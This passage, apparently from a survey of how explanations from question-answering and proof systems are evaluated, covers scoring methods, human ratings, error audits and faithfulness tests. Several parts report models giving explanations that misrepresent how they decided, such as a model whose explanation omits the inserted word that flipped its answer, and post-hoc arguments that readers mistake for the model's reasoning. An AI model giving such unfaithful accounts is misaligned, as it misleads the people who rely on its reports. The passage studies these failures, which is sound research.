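Completeness at least doubled for every system under manual scoring, and the order of the systems changed. The schema system seemed to give complete explanations twice as often as T5 under automatic scoring, but the two were level when scored by hand. On relevance, the schema system fell from first place to last, so the manual scores don't support the conclusion that schemas beat T5. With only 50 questions, the exact figures are uncertain, but a scoring method that underrates one system by 0.29 and another by 0.05 can't compare them fairly.

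For example, one question asks what generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The schema system's explanation included the facts that a light bulb generates visible light, that light is a kind of wave and that light travels fastest through a vacuum. It left out the gold fact that light *can* travel through a vacuum, which a person would infer from the last of these. The human judge accepted the explanation as complete, but its automatic score was poor.

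Anyone who reuses these measures should correct two formulas in the paper. It describes its combined score as the harmonic mean of relevance and completeness but prints it as

relevance × completeness / (relevance + completeness)

which omits a factor of 2. The results include the factor. TFR-BERT's hand-checked scores of 0.93 and 0.72 give the reported 0.81 with it and would give 0.41 without it. The appendix also divides by the wrong number when it defines graded completeness as the share of gold facts found. If a system finds two of four gold facts and lists eight facts in total, its completeness should be 2/4, but the printed formula gives 2/8.

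### Ranking facts in the TextGraphs competitions

The same problem affected a series of public competitions at the TextGraphs workshops. *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) set the task of ranking WorldTree's facts so that the gold ones come first, a task SCAR later took on.

The organizers scored each ranking by *average precision*. For every gold fact, the scoring program takes the share of gold facts among all the facts ranked at or above it, and then averages these shares:

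AP = (1/G) · Σ precision at the rank of each gold fact

G is the number of gold facts. If a question has three gold facts, ranked 1, 3 and 6, its score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3, or about 0.72. A system's final score is the mean over all questions. In Valentino and colleagues' comparison, SCAR scored 56.2 out of 100 and TF-IDF, a simple word-matching method, scored 39.4.

In this example, the facts at ranks 2, 4 and 5 count as errors even if they help explain the answer. Jansen later reviewed the top-ranked facts from earlier competitions and found that 10% to 20% were highly relevant but missing from the gold explanation.

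For the 2021 competition, the organizers therefore replaced the gold list with the teachers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6. *TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the scale with a question about why the Sun appears to move across the sky. The fact that Earth's rotation causes this apparent motion is rated 6. Lower ratings go to the facts that rotation is a kind of motion (4), that the Sun is a kind of star (2), and that Earth's tilt causes seasons (0).

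Average precision can't use graded ratings, so the organizers switched to *normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG. In its simplest form, it gives each fact credit for its rating, reduced according to its position i in the ranking:

DCG = Σ ratingᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG divides this total by the total for the best possible order. If a system ranks three facts with ratings of 6, 0 and 4 in that order, its total is 8.00. The best order would give 8.52, so the system scores 0.94.

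The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. When Jansen and colleagues compared three ranking systems by average precision against the gold explanations, TFR-BERT came last with 0.49, behind BERT with 0.54 and RoBERTa with 0.57. When they also counted every fact that the teachers rated important or core, TFR-BERT came first with 0.63, and the other two scored 0.58 and 0.61. However, TFR-BERT had an advantage because it was the only one trained on the teachers' ratings.

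On the competition's forum, a participant posting as mdda (2021), in *Evaluation Criteria*, objected that the new scoring let teams do well by guessing how the teachers had rated each fact on its own, without working out how the facts fit together. Jansen replied that nobody had yet found a way to measure both relevance and completeness for explanations this long. The gold explanations gave one complete example per question, while the ratings covered many more facts but didn't show which combinations were complete.

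Kalyan, Witteveen and Andrews (2021), in *Textgraphs-15 Shared Task System Description*, welcomed the ratings but doubted that they did much for the multi-hop part of the problem. The results suggest that this objection was fair. The second-placed team's system scored each fact by reading it with the question and answer, without considering the other facts, and reached an NDCG of 0.771. The winning system scored 0.820 and a word-matching baseline 0.501. When the organizers counted only facts that shared no words with the question or answer, which are often the ones a multi-hop explanation needs to link the others, the winner fell to 0.467 and the baseline to 0.134.

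### Scoring without a gold explanation

Another approach is to judge each step on its merits, as Weir, Sanders and colleagues did with their rules for scoring decompositions. More recent work uses large language models to judge the steps. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to reconstruct the reasoning in the introductions of 70 scientific articles as trees. The models had to label each step as deduction (applying a general rule to a case), induction (generalizing from cases) or abduction (inferring an explanation for an observation).

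ARCHE has no gold trees and uses two other measures:

- *Entity coverage* is the share of the article's key scientific concepts, usually eight to ten, that appear in the correct steps of the tree.
- *Reasoning edge accuracy* is the share of all steps that are correct. Three language models vote on whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and the majority decides.

No model did well on both step accuracy and coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its "thinking" mode, had the highest step accuracy, at 41.4%, with 54.1% coverage. Claude Opus 4 had the highest coverage, at 69.7%, but only 24.2% step accuracy. Using both measures helps because a model could score well on accuracy alone by writing a few safe steps, or on coverage alone by mentioning every concept in the article.

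Step accuracy measures both reasoning and the ability to follow a strict format, because a step with an invalid combination of labels automatically counts as wrong. The low scores therefore don't mean that most of the reasoning was bad. GPT-4o scored 15.8% overall, but the judges accepted 57% to 63% of its correctly formatted steps, depending on the type of reasoning. Grok 3 scored 33.1% overall, and the judges accepted 74% to 87% of its correctly formatted steps.

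Li and colleagues compared the panel's votes with human labels on a sample of steps. The votes matched the labels more than 88% of the time, more often than any single judge did. The sample deliberately included both unanimous and split votes, so agreement on ordinary steps could differ. The panel also included models being tested, and a model may overrate reasoning like its own. The main text lists the judges as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the appendix lists GPT-4o in place of Claude.

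Another concern is that the articles had all passed peer review, so most of their statements are probably true. GPT-4 did worst on *BaRDa* when a step was invalid but every sentence in it was true. The newer judges may do better, especially if they reason in writing first, but a single figure for agreement with people could hide a high error rate on such steps.

### Why a perfect match isn't evidence of faithfulness

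Better scoring would fix the undercounting, but it would still measure only similarity to a human explanation. EntailmentWriter matched the gold tree completely on more than a third of the questions in Task 1, even though its trees do not affect the answer.

A faithful explanation can also score zero. FAME's proof about planting a tree contains a faulty step that no annotator would write, so it can't match a gold tree. Replacing the proof with a copy of the gold tree would raise the score to 100%, but the engineers would lose their record of what went wrong.

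Judging each step without a gold tree has the same limitation. ARCHE's judges assess whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but a model can write a valid step that played no part in producing its answer. Both methods examine only the finished text, while a test of faithfulness also has to examine the system that produced it.

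## Human judgement: ratings, annotation rules and error audits

People can recognize a good proof even if it looks nothing like the gold tree, and they can point out where a bad one goes wrong. But their judgements depend on which proofs researchers show them and how the instructions define a good proof.

### Rating Entailer's proofs

Tafjord and colleagues compared Entailer's proofs with explanations from Macaw, a public question-answering system that writes its explanations as free text. They took 100 OpenBookQA questions and collected an explanation of the correct answer from each system. Six people from the researchers' own institute, aged 20 to 60, read the pairs in scrambled order without knowing that two different systems had written them. For each explanation, they answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions:

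- Does the conclusion clearly follow from the premises?
- Are all the premises correct?
- Are they all relevant?
- Does the explanation add anything useful, or does it only reword the conclusion?

The raters judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%, and found the two similar in the rest. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct. Nearly all the others were vague statements they were unsure about, such as the claim that claws are used for cracking open shells, and they marked only one premise as wrong.

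The gap between the systems is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Entailer's network was trained on EntailmentBank's trees, and Entailer also filters out low-scoring steps. Testing the same network without the filters would have separated these two influences. Tafjord and colleagues decided against this test because they considered it obvious that unfiltered proofs would be worse, so the study doesn't show how much the filters contribute.

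The raters saw only proofs of correct answers, but Entailer gets about a quarter of OpenBookQA questions wrong. True conclusions tend to come with true premises, so the 90% figure probably overstates how reliable Entailer's premises are in general. More importantly, a reader who doesn't know the answer needs to be able to recognise a bad proof. If raters had also found 70% of the proofs for wrong answers clear, the ratings would give no warning that an answer was wrong. The smooth but false proof about desert plants suggests that raters would have found at least some of those proofs clear.

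The study also used only one-step proofs, whereas most proofs from Entailer's deepest configuration had more than one level. If 70% of steps are clear and the steps are independent, every step is clear in only 49% of two-step proofs and 34% of three-step ones. In their abstract, Tafjord and colleagues give the 70% figure for generated chains of reasoning without mentioning either restriction.

### Why Entailer's proofs chose wrong answers

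Tafjord and colleagues also examined the 51 OpenBookQA questions that were answered correctly using the direct method but incorrectly using proofs. Entailer chose each wrong answer based on its proof, so flaws in the proofs help explain the mistakes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Scarce water forces desert plants closer together. |
| Near-tautology | 20% | A premise repeats the hypothesis in other words. |
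| Basic reasoning error | 10% | New leaves grow in fall because old leaves fall then. |
| Faulty abduction | 9% | Cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things. |
| Overlooked exception | 8% | Strawberries have seeds inside because fruits often do. |
| Faulty question | 20% | It is unclear whether "animal" includes humans. |

The four kinds of bad reasoning add up to 47%. Only a third of the failures involved a false premise that a user could correct, as in the imagined conversation about the magnet and the penny. In the cooking example, both premises are true, so a user would have to object to the inference itself.

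Near-tautologies are the most common reasoning error. In an invented example, Entailer supports the claim that a wooden table conducts electricity with the premises that electricity can flow through a wooden table and that anything electricity can flow through conducts electricity. The inference is valid, but the first premise only restates the claim. A rater asked only whether the conclusion follows would have to approve it.

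In all 51 cases, the network's direct scores favored the right option, but the proof led to a worse choice. A near-tautology could still win if the network scored the reworded hypothesis higher than the original, or if the right option had no strong proof.

The choice of questions also affects these percentages. The audit leaves out questions that both methods got wrong, where the network's direct judgement was also mistaken. False beliefs probably cause a larger share of those failures.

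### True facts that support a false answer

Weir, Clark and Van Durme inspected 50 proof trees that NELLIE had built for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 left something out at one step. With a sample of this size, the true share of flawed trees could plausibly be between 13% and 35%, so a correct answer from NELLIE does not guarantee a sound proof.

They also sorted 136 wrong answers to EntailmentBank questions by cause. The most common was that NELLIE had found no proof of the right option. (NELLIE's published accuracy implies fewer than 100 wrong answers on the test set, so the 136 must include other questions or come from another run.)

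Missing facts explain at least some of these failures. When Weir, Clark and Van Durme gave NELLIE a pool of everyday facts for OpenBookQA, the share of correct hypotheses it could prove rose by 9 to 12 points, and its accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points. The pool contained a fact associated with each question, so a general collection of everyday facts would probably help less.

NELLIE can also prove a wrong option from facts that are all true. A common pattern is the *property-inheritance error*, which Weir, Clark and Van Durme illustrate with penguins:

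- Penguins can fly.
  - Penguins are birds.
  - Birds can fly.

The premise "birds can fly" is ambiguous. If it means that all birds can fly, the conclusion follows but the premise is false. If it means that birds typically can, the premise is true but penguins may be an exception. Because the same words express both meanings, each sentence looks true and the step looks valid. NELLIE made this kind of error when it inferred that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem from the premises that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can harm an ecosystem.

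The armor proof has almost the same form, but it works because metals conduct without exception. Someone judging the penguin step therefore has to know something about penguins as well as the argument's form. This complicates the complaint that the conclusion influences a classifier's output on a step. Under the looser standard of entailment, using some knowledge of the conclusion is legitimate because it can reveal an exception, but it is a mistake to approve a step merely because its conclusion is true.

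### Semantic drift

Another way to reach a false answer from true facts is *semantic drift*, in which the meaning of a word or sentence shifts between steps. In NELLIE's proof that cutting wood with a saw requires light, for example, "saw" changes from a tool to a form of "see". NELLIE also used the fact that something cools when heat is transferred from it to support the claim that temperature decreases when heat is applied, which confuses an object losing heat with one gaining it.

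In *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019) analyzed mathematically why such errors build up. They imagine a hidden network of meanings, in which every link is correct, and a visible network of words that represents it imperfectly. Several words can share a meaning, one word can have several meanings, and the visible network lacks some true links and includes some false ones. A program must use only the network of words to infer whether two meanings are connected.

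Let p be the chance of a false link between words with unrelated meanings, and ε the chance of mistaking two words with different meanings for the same one. The chance that at least one of these errors joins a given pair is

q = p + ε − pε

Suppose that there are n meanings, each with λ words, and that B(d) is the largest number of meanings within d links of any one meaning. A simple program that looks for short paths can then recognize connections of length d reliably if

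q · B(d)² < 1 / (2eλ²n)

where e is about 2.718. B(d) grows quickly with distance. If every meaning has four neighbors and the network branches without loops, B(1) is 5 and B(3) is 53. Because the formula squares B(d), three steps require an error rate about 112 times lower than one step does.

Khashabi and colleagues also proved that the simple program fails at distances that grow with the logarithm of n once q reaches a constant divided by λn. If q is larger by a further factor of log n, they showed that no program that uses only the network of words can succeed at such distances.

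Even a tiny error rate can produce these results because there are so many pairs of words. In a simulation with 2,855 entities from a film database and three words for each, the critical rate was about 0.0001, or roughly one false link per word across 8,565 words. That is enough to create short paths between almost any two words, so related and unrelated pairs look alike.

These theorems don't apply directly to NELLIE or Entailer, because they concern whether two meanings are connected, whereas a proof must show that one statement follows from others. A classifier that reads whole sentences can also reject many false links. The theorems are more relevant to systems that join facts by shared words, and Khashabi and colleagues cite several early systems whose performance dropped after two or three steps. They recommended representing meaning better and using fewer steps, and doubted that very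 long chains would work without these changes. Later language models represent meaning better by taking each word's context into account. NELLIE's networks did this too but still confused the noun "saw" with the verb "see", so context reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it.

### Rules for judging a step

The people in these studies worked with short instructions or none that the researchers describe. Weir, Sanders and colleagues wrote much more detailed rules and used them to build a dataset called RDTE, short for Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment. They borrowed three criteria from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments:

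- *Relevance*: whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the conclusion. That birds have wings is more relevant to whether they can fly than that Earth has oxygen.
- *Acceptability*: whether the premise is true or, where the truth isn't common knowledge, whether the people involved would accept it.
- *Sufficiency*: whether the premises together supply all the grounds needed to make the conclusion reasonable to believe.

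They added *redundancy*, and they call a premise redundant if removing it makes no difference only because the other premises are present. A premise that would make no difference even on its own is irrelevant.

Annotators score each criterion from 1 to 5, with the help of more than 30 checks that limit the sufficiency score. The rules for ARC questions include these:

| Flaw | Highest sufficiency score |
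|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise restates the conclusion | 2 |
| A premise scores 2 or lower for truth or relevance | 3 |
| The premises omit something a 10-year-old wouldn't work out | 3 |
| The premises omit only something a 10-year-old would work out | 4 |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass. One decomposition, which scored 2, was meant to show that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they show only that erosion *could* have widened the canyon, and the third adds little.

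The rules don't catch every near-tautology. They lift the limit of 2 if one premise rewords the conclusion and another explains the difference in wording, as in the invented proof about the wooden table. That proof would still fail, but only because its first premise is false.

### What the annotators found

Four of the paper's authors applied the rules to decompositions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote, 267 for ARC questions and 775 for HotpotQA. Two people judged each decomposition. Only 27% passed, while 49% had at least one irrelevant premise and 36% had at least one redundant premise. Of the decompositions that the annotators checked for truth, 28% contained a false premise.

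The sample consisted of raw proposals from the middle of a search, before any filtering, and deliberately included attempts to prove wrong answers. So the pass rate doesn't mean that 73% of the steps in a finished proof would be bad, but it does show that the filter has many bad steps to remove.

Weir, Sanders and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

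| Dataset | Raw agreement | α |
|---|---|---|
| RDTE | 79% | 0.53 |
| Steps written by Entailer | 70% | 0.34 |
| Steps written by GPT-3 | 61% | 0.31 |

An alpha of 0.53 means that the annotators disagreed 47% as much as chance would predict, compared with 66% and 69% for the two older datasets. *BaRDa* draws on those older datasets but keeps only the steps with the highest agreement. The RDTE figures describe the ratings before the annotators discussed their differences. Most of the disagreements were slips, such as overlooking one of the many checks.

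The detailed rules probably explain some of the higher agreement, but the annotators were also different. RDTE's annotators had written the rules and practised on examples together, whereas crowdworkers had labelled Entailer's steps with little guidance. The fairest test would give the same rules to people who did not help write them. Even RDTE's agreement is below 0.667, which researchers often treat as the minimum for tentative conclusions. For the final labels, the annotators discussed every decomposition that one had passed and the other had failed.

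### How well models apply the rules

A search engine can't ask four researchers about each step, so Weir, Sanders and colleagues tested how well models reproduce the labels. They combined each model's precision P and recall R in a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The results for the ARC decompositions were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
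| GPT-4 with the rules and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 |
| GPT-4 with *BaRDa*'s instructions | 40 | 72 | 44 |
| ChatGPT with the rules and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 |
| Entailer's network | 45 | 68 | 48 |
| NELLIE's smaller classifier | 33 | 76 | 37 |
| The same classifier, retrained on GPT-4's judgements | 68 | 57 | 66 |

The detailed rules helped GPT-4 considerably but did not help ChatGPT, which accepted almost everything. GPT-4 was also more lenient than the experts. Its score of 59 treats only decompositions it rated 5 as accepted. When a rating of 4 was enough, as it was for the human annotators, GPT-4 accepted every good decomposition, but about half of those it accepted were bad. No model reached 70 on either set of questions.

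The retrained classifier outscored GPT-4, its teacher model, by being stricter, but it also rejected 43% of the good decompositions. That strictness is reasonable in a search with dozens of candidates, where losing one good decomposition often leaves others, but it would be a poor fit for a classroom teacher grading a single explanation.

### What stricter filtering did to TREEWISE's trees

TREEWISE is the search engine in which Weir, Sanders and colleagues tried out their new classifiers. For each statement it wants to prove, it takes these steps:

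1. It retrieves passages and checks whether any of them entails the statement. If one does, that branch is finished.
2. It checks whether the statement rewords one it has already considered, and if so reuses the earlier work.
3. It has ChatGPT draw about 30 simple conclusions from the passages.
4. It has ChatGPT propose decompositions, with some of the prompts encouraging it to use those conclusions.
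5. It merges duplicates and discards decompositions that the classifiers reject.
6. It repeats the process on the premises that remain.

NELLIE searched only backwards from the hypothesis. TREEWISE's third step also works forwards from the text, which helps when the facts are in long passages rather than stored as short sentences. TREEWISE can also use three or more premises in a step, while NELLIE always used two.

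To score a finished tree, Weir, Sanders and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every step by the RDTE rules and took the lowest rating. They call the result *tree integrity*. They compared TREEWISE with its new classifiers against a version with older ones:

| Questions and source of facts | New classifiers | Old classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree | 75.2 | 71.6 |
| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 74.7 | 71.9 |
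| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 66.6 | 62.9 |

The new classifiers raised integrity by about three to four points each time. Simpler methods that wrote trees without a systematic search scored at most 69.5 on EntailmentBank questions, so searching seems to have improved the trees at least as much as the new classifiers.

The gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4 supplied the judgements that trained the new classifiers and then graded the trees. A classifier that had learned GPT-4's mistakes would accept the steps that GPT-4 overrates. The rank correlation between GPT-4's sufficiency scores and human scores was only 0.61 for ARC and 0.44 for HotpotQA, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Weir, Sanders and colleagues don't report a human rating of the finished trees.

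Better accuracy could also account for part of the gain. False premises lower a tree's score under the rules, so trees for wrong answers should tend to score lower, and TREEWISE gave more right answers with the new classifiers. If, for example, trees for wrong answers scored 30 points lower on average, the 6.4-point rise in accuracy with WorldTree would by itself add about two points to the average integrity.

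### Sufficient for whom?

One objection to the RDTE rules is that no single standard of sufficiency exists. Weir, Sanders and colleagues largely accept this, citing the philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who calls sufficiency a "placeholder" for whatever standard suits the situation. They wrote separate rules for ARC and HotpotQA and expect other subjects to need careful rules of their own.

Under the ARC rules, annotators decide how much detail an explanation needs by imagining a 10-year-old reader, and a different reader would change the labels. WorldTree's annotators wrote for a five-year-old, who might need to be told that steel is a metal, while a physicist might find the whole armor proof redundant. The science teachers who rated facts for Jansen and colleagues also differed on how much detail was needed.

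For HotpotQA, the annotators didn't rate whether premises were true, because few people know facts like an actor's year of birth. Some decompositions of wrong HotpotQA answers therefore passed, and a "sufficient" step may rest on a false premise in HotpotQA but not in ARC.

Weir, Sanders and colleagues penalize redundancy in proofs partly because proving the same thing twice wastes search time. A child reading the proof might welcome the repetition, so part of the score reflects search efficiency rather than the proof's value to a reader.

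Despite this objection, the rules aren't arbitrary. If researchers name the reader and write down what that reader can be expected to work out, other people can apply the standard and measure how well they agree. But a percentage of "valid" steps is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used. In the older datasets, annotators with brief instructions approved most steps, and Weir, Sanders and colleagues found many of those steps redundant, irrelevant or fallacious. Different judges with different standards rated 78% of NELLIE's trees and 46% of FAME's as acceptable, so we can't tell from these figures which system reasons better.

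### Do proofs help people catch wrong answers?

No published study appears to have tested whether entailment trees from systems such as Entailer or NELLIE help people reject wrong answers. Three recent experiments with other kinds of explanation come closest.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. Some read plain text, while others used an interactive diagram with arrows connecting the steps.

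| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The faulty step is harder to guess, and the diagram had a clear advantage in helping students find it. But the diagram also had color coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. Interactive text with similar features scored 79.3% on finding the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy among the interactive formats, so the benefit may have little to do with showing reasoning as a connected structure.

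*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used displays that look more like entailment trees. Its system turns a language model's reasoning into a map of premises, intermediate conclusions and objections. In a study with 204 people, the maps helped users match their trust to whether the answer was right when the questions tested verbal reasoning, especially if they were hard. On visual questions, the maps made this worse. Yet users tended to find the maps more demanding and less satisfying on verbal questions, where they helped, and more engaging on visual ones, where they did harm. The raters' preference for Entailer's proofs is therefore poor evidence that those proofs would help people spot mistakes.

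In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, choosing ones that participants mostly couldn't solve themselves. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Explanation shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
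|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning text and one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong answers. This only partly supports the abstract's conclusion that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

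Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, at 83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. Yet a different model had written that argument after the answer was fixed. People evidently couldn't tell a post-hoc explanation from a record of the model's reasoning, a confusion that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

An entailment tree for a single answer is also a one-sided argument. It may still do better than free text, because a reader can check each premise separately and NELLIE's leaves also point to a source. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which showing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

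Entailer and NELLIE could also show proofs for more than one answer without much extra work, since they already search for a proof of every option. Showing the runner-up's best proof next to the winner's would let readers compare them. Some of the people who helped design Graphionale asked for something similar, because they prefer to eliminate weak options first and then compare the rest.

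## Controlled experiments: does the answer depend on the proof?

To find out whether an answer depends on its proof, researchers have to change one thing, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Reading the finished proof can't show what the system would have answered if the proof had been different. If Entailer picks the suit of armor because metal conducts electricity, then reversing that premise should lower the answer's score, but adding an irrelevant one, such as that metal is shiny, should not. The second check is as important as the first, because a system whose answers shift after any change isn't following its stated reasons.

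Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that such experiments can test. An explanation has *causal* faithfulness if the prediction depends on the preceding reasoning, and *explanatory* faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. A post-hoc explanation can't be causally faithful because it is produced after the prediction, but it could still describe the decision accurately. System-level faithfulness is a causal claim about the proof, while component-level faithfulness is closer to the explanatory kind.

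### Adding and correcting facts

The simplest intervention on a proof system is to change the facts it can use. Weir, Clark and Van Durme did this when they gave NELLIE the pool of everyday facts that raised its OpenBookQA accuracy by 11 to 12 points. For the armor question, the pool supplied the missing fact that a suit of armor is made of metal. NELLIE gained most when it could build decompositions around retrieved facts, which added about 5 points of accuracy over generating both premises and then looking for matches in the collection.

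The experiment only added true facts. Adding false facts or removing true ones would have shown whether worse facts also make NELLIE's answers worse.

Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, tested corrections as well as additions. Their system, TeachMe, gives Entailer a memory, which turns the imagined conversation about the magnet and the penny into a working program. The memory holds English sentences from users, and the network itself never changes. For each new question, TeachMe takes these steps:

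1. It retrieves up to five sentences from memory that share words with the question.
2. It gives them to the network as context for writing and scoring proofs.
3. It makes the network write one proof that starts from each retrieved sentence, and one more without that constraint.
4. It chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

A user who disagrees with an answer can correct a premise, supply a missing one or block the inference.

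In the main experiment, a program played the user. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program stored the main science fact behind that question. TeachMe then answered new questions:

| Test | Direct answer | Proofs, empty memory | Proofs, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 75.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| QuaRTz | 74.1% | 73.6% | 75.9% |

The gain on OpenBookQA is 22 questions out of 500. Since 74 answers changed from wrong to right, about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Entailer samples its premises at random. The gains also depend on many test questions relying on the same science facts as the training questions. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues re-split QuaRTz to create this overlap.

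In an analysis of 50 of the 74 improved answers, the winning proof used a relevant fact from memory in 28 cases and a remotely related one in 10. In the other 12, TeachMe retrieved a fact that merely shared words with the question, then linked it to the right answer with an incoherent proof.

Eight people from the researchers' institute also taught TeachMe by correcting it on five questions. Its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%, and the teaching took 19 minutes on average. The users more often pointed out a missing fact (24% of their actions) or gave TeachMe a new one to use (37%) than marked a fact as false (12%), although correcting false beliefs was the benefit that Tafjord and colleagues had imagined.

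These results support the practical claim that proofs let people change a system's answers by changing its facts, without retraining it. But the proof doesn't always reveal what caused the change. One question asked which of several options uses gills to breathe in water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, though a bad proof for penguins scored nearly as high. After teaching, it retrieved the irrelevant sentence "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate". Having that sentence in the context shifted the scores slightly, and TeachMe chose penguins instead. The proof for penguins did determine the answer, so TeachMe was still faithful at the system level. But a proof tree doesn't list the context in which the network scored it, so a reader might never connect the error to a sentence about navigation.

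### Testing the judge of each step

A system can respond to new facts even if its step scores don't depend on the premises. In Entailer, each premise has its own truth score, so a false premise lowers the proof score regardless of the entailment classifier's output. The classifier therefore needs a separate test of whether it uses the premises.

*Belief bias* is people's tendency to accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe and reject good arguments for conclusions they don't. GPT-4's results on *BaRDa* suggest that it has the same tendency. It judged 87.1% of the statements and 79.2% of the reasoning steps correctly, but its accuracy on steps varied greatly with the combination of the statements' truth and the step's validity.

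Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias in syllogisms by averaging two gaps in accuracy:

CE = ½ [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

CE stands for "content effect". It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility completely determines the verdict. The last column below applies this formula to the results of Clark and colleagues, counting a step as plausible if all its statements are true:

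| Model | Valid, all true | Valid, some false | Invalid, all true | Invalid, some false | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie) | 96.3% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 17.4% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 93.6% | 83.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 58.1% | 31.1% | 84.5% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 92.1% | 75.2% | 42.1% | 90.0% | 0.32 |

The smallest model, curie, called nearly every step valid. It therefore did worst on invalid steps with true statements but showed almost no belief bias by this measure. GPT-4 did worse whenever truth and validity conflicted, as expected from belief bias. Part of its gap may still come from differences between the groups of steps, because GPT-3 wrote most of the invalid steps with true statements and Entailer wrote many of the others.

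A classifier with this bias toward true conclusions would undermine a hybrid's component-level faithfulness, but accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. The right answer to a science question is usually the true hypothesis, so the bias raises that answer's score and may even improve accuracy.

Newer models seem to have much less of this bias, although most of the evidence comes from syllogisms. Bertolazzi and colleagues found an index of 0.213 for Qwen3-14B when it answered immediately and 0.014 when it reasoned in writing first. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), GPT-5-mini scored 99.7% on Japanese syllogisms in which logic conflicts with belief, while two Claude models from early 2024 scored 20.3% and 7.2%.

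Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models scored 10.8 points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under two points for the best models and reached 46.9 for the worst.

The large gaps may have a different cause. The totals in the paper imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group are. A model that called everything invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, without taking belief into account. The small gaps are easier to trust, because a general preference for either verdict would have widened them.

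Small models still have trouble with belief bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that penalized this bias and, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), used 960 syllogisms. A version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters was strongly biased on its own. That is a concern for proof search, which favors small, fast classifiers.

Siegel and colleagues tested individual entailment judgements by inserting random words. In one example, the text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building. Asked whether this entails that the older man is outdoors, Qwen2.5-72B put 99.8% probability on "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", the model put 93.8% on "entailment". It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which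 would have applied equally to the original text, and didn't mention the new word. Most inserted words had little effect, but the example shows that an irrelevant word can change the model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

### Cutting and corrupting chains of thought

Researchers have run many more interventions on free-text chains of thought than on entailment trees. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 chains per question, averaging about four sentences each.

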